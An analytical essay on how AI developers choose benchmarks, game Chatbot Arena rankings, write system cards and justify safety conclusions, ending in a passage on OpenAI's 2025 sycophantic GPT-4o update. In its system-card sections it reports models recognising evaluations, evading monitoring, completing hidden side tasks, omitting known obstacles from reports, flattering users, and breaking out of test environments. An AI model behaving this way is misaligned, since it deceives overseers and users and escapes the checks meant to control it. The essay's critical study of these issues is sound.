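The figure of zero depends partly on what counts as safety. Two of the benchmarks cover health questions, a category that Baack and colleagues define to include the safety of the answers. Another 11 test factual accuracy, which also matters to users, and one of these, SimpleQA, was the eighth most popular benchmark of the year.

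Developers did run safety tests in this period. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks developers used in recent releases. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for social bias in August 2025, and xAI tested Grok 4.1 for sycophancy and for knowledge useful in making weapons that November. Both launches fall within the year that Baack and colleagues studied, so the results presumably appeared in system cards or similar documents. Developers seem to have wanted these results, and perhaps wanted to publish them, without thinking them worth advertising.

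The lack of highlighted safety benchmarks tells us little about how developers differ. Anthropic's mission is about a safe transition to powerful AI, while Meta's doesn't mention safety, yet neither highlighted any safety benchmarks. Either safety ranks below performance at all 11 companies, or the people who write launch announcements think readers want to know what is new and how well it works. Similarly, a car maker may leave crash tests out of its advertisements even if its engineers spend years on them.

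### Why a developer highlights a test

A developer may highlight a test because it trained the model for that kind of work, because it thinks buyers care about the result, or because the model happened to do well. Often all three are true. A company that sells coding tools will train its models to write code, advertise their coding scores, and probably do better at coding than a company that doesn't. Only how the developer trains its models shows directly what it optimizes them for.

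A developer can produce an impressive table through luck and selection, without any special priorities. If three equally good labs run the same 30 tests, each will come first on about ten of them and can truthfully publish a table of only those. Developers also have some freedom in how they run a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

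A developer that picks tests because it wins them would be expected to drop a test when a rival overtakes it and bring the test back when it leads again. Many benchmarks appeared only once in 2025, which fits this pattern. But a developer may also drop a test because its last model scored close to 100%, leaving the next one almost no room to improve, and 28.1% of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data were first published in 2025. A developer would provide better evidence by announcing its list of tests before it had the results, because outsiders could then check whether it reported the ones it lost.

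The clearest sign of marketing is when developers describe the same test as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The label affects neither the test nor the training, so these choices must reflect how the developer wanted to present the result.

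Developers also kept using tests after critics had found mistakes in them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of this test in the 2025 announcements came after that report. A lab that wanted only to measure its model accurately would have had a reason to switch. However, chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the questions, so an error rate of 29% there would affect roughly 5% of the whole test. Labs may have judged that a slightly faulty score was more useful than a sound one because buyers could compare it across models.

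Evidence of what a developer trained for has to come from something other than the score it highlights. A model trained for a skill should also do well on new tests of that skill that nobody at the lab has seen, and should have improved more at that skill than at others. If the lab trained for the test itself, the model will do well on that test but worse than expected on the new ones. Sometimes the developer says what it trained for. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model received "targeted training for professional environments", such as producing spreadsheets and presentations. That statement is part of a sales pitch, but it describes the training, and OpenAI's staff know whether it is true.

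### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some of the most detailed evidence about selection comes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

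Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once and could publish the best version's score without revealing the others. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic labs had none. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

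A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck. If a developer submits several versions of a model, the highest score will on average exceed the expected score of any one version, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high.

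Real versions differ from one another, which increases the possible gain. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions.

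The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but it means a developer who chooses the higher score is benefiting from luck. Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It said larger labs submit more because they develop more models.

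Private testing also gives a developer data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To measure how much such data help, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little at other tasks, as expected when a developer trains for a test. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

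Developers can reasonably use the leaderboard to choose between versions of a model, since they all end up with several candidates and have to pick one. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help with that choice. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted was different from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version so that voters could judge it separately.

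Meta had therefore tuned a model to win votes and advertised its rank, but released a different model. It probably wanted the high rank because buyers and journalists pay attention to it. If Meta had simply thought the tuned version was better, it could have released that one. Votes measure approval, and Willison notes that answers with bulleted lists or of a particular length tend to do well. Meta may have decided that the tuned version's style would annoy people in daily use, in which case it knew the score was a poor guide to quality.

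Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A developer that wants a score listed before the release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if that proves false. Arena also keeps public lists of retired models and of changes to its methods. But developers can still test several versions privately and see the results, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of versions they withdraw. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score. Arena has a commercial reason to refuse, because the labs it ranks now pay it for private evaluations, according to Sacra's *Perception of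 Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

### Two launches in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The table compares the openings of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | The world's most intelligent model, and one aligned with human intent | A model for "the most daunting technical challenges" |
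| First evidence | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 100% on ExploitBench | Work done in testing, including software migrations, three electronic devices and two open problems in physics |
| Safety | Alignment, with no score attached | Safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| Left out | A score on one of OpenAI's own tests of economically useful work | The cost of a finished task |

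OpenAI opened with tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and cybersecurity on which Astra scored close to the maximum. The Next Web (2026) also lists less flattering results, such as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, though that was still well above the previous model's 37.3%. One would expect this order from a developer that leads with its best results. It also suits the story OpenAI wanted to tell. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he believed the company had reached AGI.

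TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI had left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work. The omission is interesting because OpenAI defines AGI by how well AI does valuable work and built the benchmark to test that. The score may have been disappointing, or the test may have become too easy or out of date. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the result.

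OpenAI presented its model's perfect score on ExploitBench as an achievement. A developer could equally have reported it as a warning, because a model that is good at attacking software is useful to defenders but dangerous if attackers use it. Whether a result counts as a capability or a risk is therefore partly the developer's choice.

Anthropic put more weight on price and speed. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the company's first post to developers on X gave only the speed and the new prices, and that a table of 14 benchmarks followed 30 seconds later. Anthropic apparently judged its audience well, since *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), a news story published within an hour, led with record scores and a 20% price cut.

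Anthropic advertised prices per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so a model that writes more tokens can cost more per task even at a lower price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, an independent test of the model at its highest setting, ranked it first of 74 models for intelligence and last of 73 for cost. An average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. Anthropic's claim that the model is cheaper and faster than its predecessor can still be true. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the model not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so many buyers may not need it for everyday work.

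Comparing several launches by one company helps to separate its lasting priorities from what was new at each launch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the first sentence of the announcement said that the company had made the model "safe for general use". In the November announcement, the safety section came after those on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science. Anthropic had different news to report each time. In June the public could use a model of this class for the first time, and by November the model had become cheaper and better. The change in order therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety.

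The order of the scores can also depend on what a rival has just done. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, began with a test of scientific research on which, according to the software company Vellum, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. Two days later OpenAI reported that Astra had raised its score on a science benchmark from 22.4% to 64.6%. The matching figure suggests that it was the same test. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) emphasised other parts of the launch, including lower costs and new privacy protections for business users, and suggested that answering customers' concerns might become the standard way to release a model.

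Benchmark scores are better evidence of a developer's values when it accepts a lower score for the sake of something else. Anthropic's safeguards led Fable 5 to decline 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Testers who let an older model, Opus 4.8, answer the declined questions still ranked Fable 5 at or near the top. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On one index, though, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74%. Anthropic kept the safeguards, whereas a lab that cared only about its rank would have loosened them before the launch. But Anthropic also offered the fallback to Opus 4.8, which recovered much of the lost score.

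## What do system cards show when set beside stated missions?

System cards contain most of the safety results that developers leave out of their launch announcements. A card can be as long as its developer likes, so lack of space doesn't explain a missing test. An outsider can therefore compare a card with the developer's stated mission to see which of the mission's goals the developer tried to measure.

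### Matching missions to tests

To compare a system card with a mission, an analyst can split the mission into clauses and list, for each one, the tests in the card whose bad results would be a good reason to think the developer was failing at it. The analyst then notes which clauses have no tests. Matching tests to clauses takes some judgment. For instance, a mathematics score has some bearing on whether a model benefits humanity, but too little to count as a measure of it.

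Anthropic's stated mission is that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Most of the tests in the card concern safety. Anthropic checked whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, break into software or run a propaganda campaign. It also looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, such as deceiving the people overseeing the model. Anthropic also measured how well the model could do AI research, to see how close it came to being transformative.

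The clause about the world gets much less attention. Anthropic tested political even-handedness, election integrity and social bias, but the card has no section on jobs or on who gains and loses from the technology. Anthropic publishes separate research on how people use AI at work, but doesn't treat the subject as something to test before a launch.

The table applies the method to five developers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's newest card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) summarises the 2025 cards for Gemini 3, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1, all of which now have successors.

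| Card | Main safety and documentation subjects | Clauses the tests bear on | Clauses with little or no testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment, user wellbeing, the model's own welfare | "safely", "transformative AI" | The world making the transition |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, resistance to misuse, misalignment | "artificial general intelligence" | "benefits all of humanity" |
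| Google, Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety | "build AI responsibly" | "to benefit humanity" |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks, fine-tuning | "the technology that makes it possible" | "human connection" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risk, data and training | None directly | "Understand the Universe" |

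System cards resemble one another much more than the missions do. Meta and xAI promise nothing about safety in their missions, yet both reported on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission on its tax return, but most of what Mowshowitz describes in its newest card concerns safety. A reader with only the cards would struggle to match the companies to their missions. Weapons tests, like widely reported benchmarks, are therefore weak evidence of what any one developer values. Industry custom and new disclosure laws probably explain much of the similarity.

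xAI's card fits its mission least well. A model that knows a lot of biology could help researchers understand the universe, but xAI's card treats such knowledge mainly as a hazard.

None of the five developers did much to test whether its model benefits people. They have a reasonable excuse, because a developer can test for many harms before launch by asking experts to try to cause them, while the benefits depend on what millions of people later do with the model. Some partial tests are still possible. Anthropic reported two benchmarks of how well its model works in different languages, which is one measure of whether AI serves all of humanity. A developer with a year of usage data could also report whether its users were better off, and not reporting this would be stronger evidence of what it values than not testing for benefits before launch.

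### A closer look at two cards

The cards differ more in the results they report than in the topics they cover. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed reporting on the whole system. The next table compares more recent cards from the same two companies.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
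|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | Treated as able to help make known weapons; below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry; High for AI self-improvement |
| User-welfare tests | Suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety, bias | Sycophancy, in the earlier card for GPT-5 |
| Unfavourable results | More harmful answers than recent models, less honesty under pressure, greater skill at covert tasks | More omission of known obstacles, weaker resistance to jailbreaks before adjustments, greater skill at evading monitoring in some tests |
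| Outside testers | METR, Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics and others | UK AI Security Institute |
| Length | 212 pages | A set of web pages |
| Date | 1 September 2026, the day of the launch | Out by 21 November 2026 |

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm are the most detailed evidence here about users' welfare. Anthropic had another model play a person in distress over a long conversation, then recorded how often Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did so in 60% of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points, through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. The figure was 94% in Anthropic's app, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions.

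Anthropic's experts also noticed that the model's responses sometimes implied self-harm was an effective way of coping. Before launch, the company added language to the app's system prompt to discourage this, but reported that the change only partly solved the problem. It encouraged companies using the API to add similar protections.

This is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the existence of the test, because the result changed the product. But the change protected only users of Anthropic's own app. People using another company's product depend on that company to follow Anthropic's advice. Anthropic might reply that other companies know their users better, and that some need a model without Anthropic's instructions. An outsider would learn more from whether Anthropic ever checks that those companies took the advice.

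### Why length is weak evidence

A comparison that circulated in July 2026 listed system cards of 319 pages for Claude Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The first figure is correct for Fable 5, which came out in June. The other two depend on what one counts, because OpenAI also publishes its cards as web pages, which have no fixed page count, and Google puts some safety results in separate documents.

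The system card for Fable 5.1 has 212 pages, a third fewer than the card for Fable 5, published less than three months earlier. The newer card is probably shorter because Fable 5.1 was an update, so Anthropic could refer readers to what it had already written. The difference in length is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic became less concerned about safety.

Much of a long card may also have little to do with public safety. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic devotes 40 pages to capabilities, 27 to the model's own welfare, and about four to users' mental health. The last few pages list websites that the model couldn't visit during one test. Model welfare is a new subject with no standard tests, so the company has more to explain, and the page counts don't measure how much it cares about each subject.

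Long cards are also hard to use. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Some cards were mostly about capabilities and others mostly about safety or behaviour. Even when two developers reported the same benchmark, they often ran it under different conditions. A developer could bury a bad result in a document that few people finish, although both Anthropic and OpenAI put several bad results in their opening summaries.

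The depth of a card seems to reflect its developer's habits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The number of safety-related terms in a card depended on who made the model and had almost no relation to the model's popularity, so developers apparently did not write more when more people relied on their models. But Chae and colleagues counted keywords, and a developer can mention a risk without having tested for it.

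### What transparency scores measure

Scoring cards by content avoids some of the problems with scoring them by length. Mamirov and colleagues listed what they thought model documentation should include and weighted each item, giving 45% of the total to safety evaluations and critical risks. They had three language models search for public documentation on each item and decide by majority vote whether it was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

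The biggest gaps were in deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. Each was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50 models. The developers lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all scored about 80%. That is a surprising tie, since Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released later, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation. One reason may be that the scoring rewards coverage. A developer gets full marks for a specific account of its jailbreak tests, whether the tests were good or bad and whether the model passed or failed. The judges also don't check that the account is true.

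The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team published that December, gives a very different picture. xAI shared last place with 14 points out of 100, while IBM came first with 95. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The index covers every stage of a model, from the data and computing power used to build it to what happens after its release. Its researchers found companies especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects that use has. One would need this information to judge the mission clauses about benefiting humanity.

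The same company can therefore look open or secretive, depending on which questions are asked. Neither score measures how much a developer cares about safety. IBM may be more open than OpenAI partly because it has less to lose by describing its training data to competitors.

Even a card that covers everything may be impossible to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model and test score, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers'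 5% threshold about half the time.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card and published a short one about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days of the release, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app, so calling it experimental didn't limit how many people it could affect.

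OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason is less convincing because OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and an early version of that card also said the model was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was at first available only to software developers, which may have made a card seem less urgent.

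xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card in August. In the meantime, an adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had to take this on trust for several weeks.

In each case, the developer may have finished its safety tests before the launch. A late card is therefore evidence of how much a developer values telling the public about its tests, not of how much it values the tests themselves. Finishing a card on time may mean launching a few days later, so a developer that repeatedly launches without one is putting speed ahead of disclosure.

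Developers have since begun to publish system cards more promptly. Anthropic now publishes a card with each release, and OpenAI promised before launching GPT-6 Astra that its card would come out with the model. But tying cards to releases leaves out models that a company uses only internally, a gap that became visible in 2026. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 mentions two such models, Model 1 and Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release. Anthropic discusses them in a separate risk report, which it publishes less often. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

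A model can do harm before its launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. System cards describe those public safeguards, so someone who had read every card would have learned little about the conditions in which the break-in happened.

### Do the tests support the safety conclusions?

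A developer can publish a full set of results on time and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their results meant their models were safe.

OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons but couldn't yet do so. The model did well on one of the four tests OpenAI reported and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman pointed out that these scores seem to suggest the opposite, and that OpenAI didn't say what scores would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model to people. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what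 they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models because they tested them badly. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and about 0.72 when the company allowed it several attempts.

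If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 10% figure is appropriate if a single failure would end an attacker's plan, and the 65% figure is appropriate if the attacker can keep trying and can recognise a success.

One reader defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that models do much better on tests than in real work, where they have to keep track of a long project and learn as they go. This is a plausible reason for calling a model safe even though it beats experts at answering questions. But the companies should have made this argument themselves, and if it is right, the tests they reported were not the ones that mattered.

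Anthropic's newer system cards partly address this criticism. For the Mythos 5.1 tests, the company said that a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks was notable, and reported scores of 0.81 and 0.87. It then treated the model as dangerous enough to need its safeguards against known weapons. For AI research, it said it would expect a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85% on an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

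The conclusion about novel weapons is harder to check. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists. In one exercise, Frontier Design Group asked small teams of biologists and AI experts to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat a team of specialists on every measure. That seems to count against Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls below the threshold. Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence, including the model's lack of original ideas, its poor judgment and the fact that no expert had rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. The company may well be right, but there is no published rule for combining these findings.

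Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the next card. He agrees that the model is below the threshold for novel weapons and thinks most of Anthropic's decisions of this kind are good. But he says the company ultimately decides by "vibes" and should explain what higher number would have changed the result. He disagrees with Anthropic about AI research, citing an estimate by METR, a research organisation that studies AI risks, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as three. In September, one of Anthropic's reasons for judging Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold was the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up. With the estimate so close to two, the conclusion depends heavily on how one measures the speed-up.

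Developers have also changed the kind of argument they make. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as having High capability in cybersecurity and biology, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. In these areas it now claims that its safeguards are strong enough, rather than that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained capability thresholds is somewhat less relevant here, but outsiders now need evidence that the safeguards work against determined attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that when it already has safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

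Models can also undermine the tests by recognising them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's position is getting worse, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same scores. The results neither prove nor rule out that the model behaves this way.

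Outside testing helps only if readers know what the testers examined. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access to the model over ten business days, received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic and interviewed an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. In the card's summary, Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment, but METR stated that its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

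### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic makes its fullest argument about misalignment in a separate document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, considers whether its models might act against the company's wishes in a way that leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and gave three main kinds of reason:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful plans without anyone noticing.
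- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that Anthropic hasn't discovered is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases, though Anthropic was less confident about this if a model were misaligned throughout.

METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July had been low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

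It matters which reason one accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 4% chance of being able to act covertly, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. If these are independent, the developer's estimate of the risk is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.20, or 0.04%. A sceptic who trusts only the figure for covert ability can conclude only that the risk is at most 4%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to act covertly and the other figures stay the same, the developer's estimate rises to 0.5%, while the sceptic's upper limit rises to 50%.

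The later cards suggest this part of the argument is getting weaker. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than its earlier models, though it argued that the risk remained low. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. A conclusion that was reasonable for the July models may therefore not hold for their successors unless Anthropic can also show that its training and monitoring work.

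METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help someone exploit it. But outsiders reading other cards should allow for the possibility that the public evidence is more flattering than the full evidence. Anthropic also deserves credit for giving critics the material they needed to reach a less favourable view.

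### Publishing embarrassing results

The best evidence in the cards is what developers report against their own interests. A company that wanted only to sell its model would have little reason to report that the model was less honest under pressure than its predecessors, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reported that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

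OpenAI has done the same. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI had listed among the main points a fall in monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI had also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor partly undercuts that comparison.

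Such admissions are still limited evidence. Some also advertise the model, as a high score on a hacking test can, and a developer may disclose an incident that it expects to become public anyway. Developers also leave results out of their cards. The capabilities chapter of the Fable 5.1 card covers only about three dozen benchmarks, though Anthropic gave METR scores for 212. Most of the missing scores are probably uninteresting, but readers can't check whether they are.

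Corrections are another sign that somebody takes the documents seriously. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the next day it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the reported setting at which the model had done best on one benchmark, as well as the model's name on several charts. These corrections were easy for Anthropic to make, and none of them changed a conclusion about safety. A developer that withdrew a safety conclusion after finding a mistake in its tests would provide much stronger evidence.

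## What do decisions to release or withhold a model show?

A developer reports what it found out about a model in a system card, then acts on those findings when it decides whether to launch. Four decisions by OpenAI are worth comparing because its stated mission was the same each time. In April 2025 it launched an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after a delay, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

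### How a flattering model passed review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and approved the GPT-4o update it had launched a week earlier, in April. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

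Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In the earlier invented example, a flattering answer outscored a frank one once the weight on approval passed about 0.57. Suppose the weight starts at 0.45 and three changes each add 0.05. Any one change raises the weight to 0.50, so an engineer who tests it alone still sees frank answers score higher. All three raise it to 0.60, and flattering answers score higher. This can happen without anyone choosing flattery, and engineers have to test the combined model to notice it.

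OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Slightly off, according to some testers |
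| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process didn't include one | None |

OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking. It also tested for hallucination and deception but mostly just tracked the results, so a bad score on either would probably not have stopped the April update.

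OpenAI was not tracking sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of that work was yet part of the launch process.

A list of blocking evaluations shows which harms a developer has decided in advance not to accept for the sake of a launch. In early 2025, OpenAI's list mostly covered harms that a malicious person might do with the model's help, and it gave much less protection to well-meaning users harmed by a model that agreed with everything they said. OpenAI said that it had not made personal advice a primary focus and that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for it much more over the previous year. That explains why the list was out of date,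 but OpenAI had already discussed the risk and could have added a test sooner.

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings. If users approve of flattery, this training makes the model more flattering, and its ratings in the test rise. OpenAI could therefore expect a good result whether the update had made the model more useful or only more flattering.

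### The decision to launch, and the reversal

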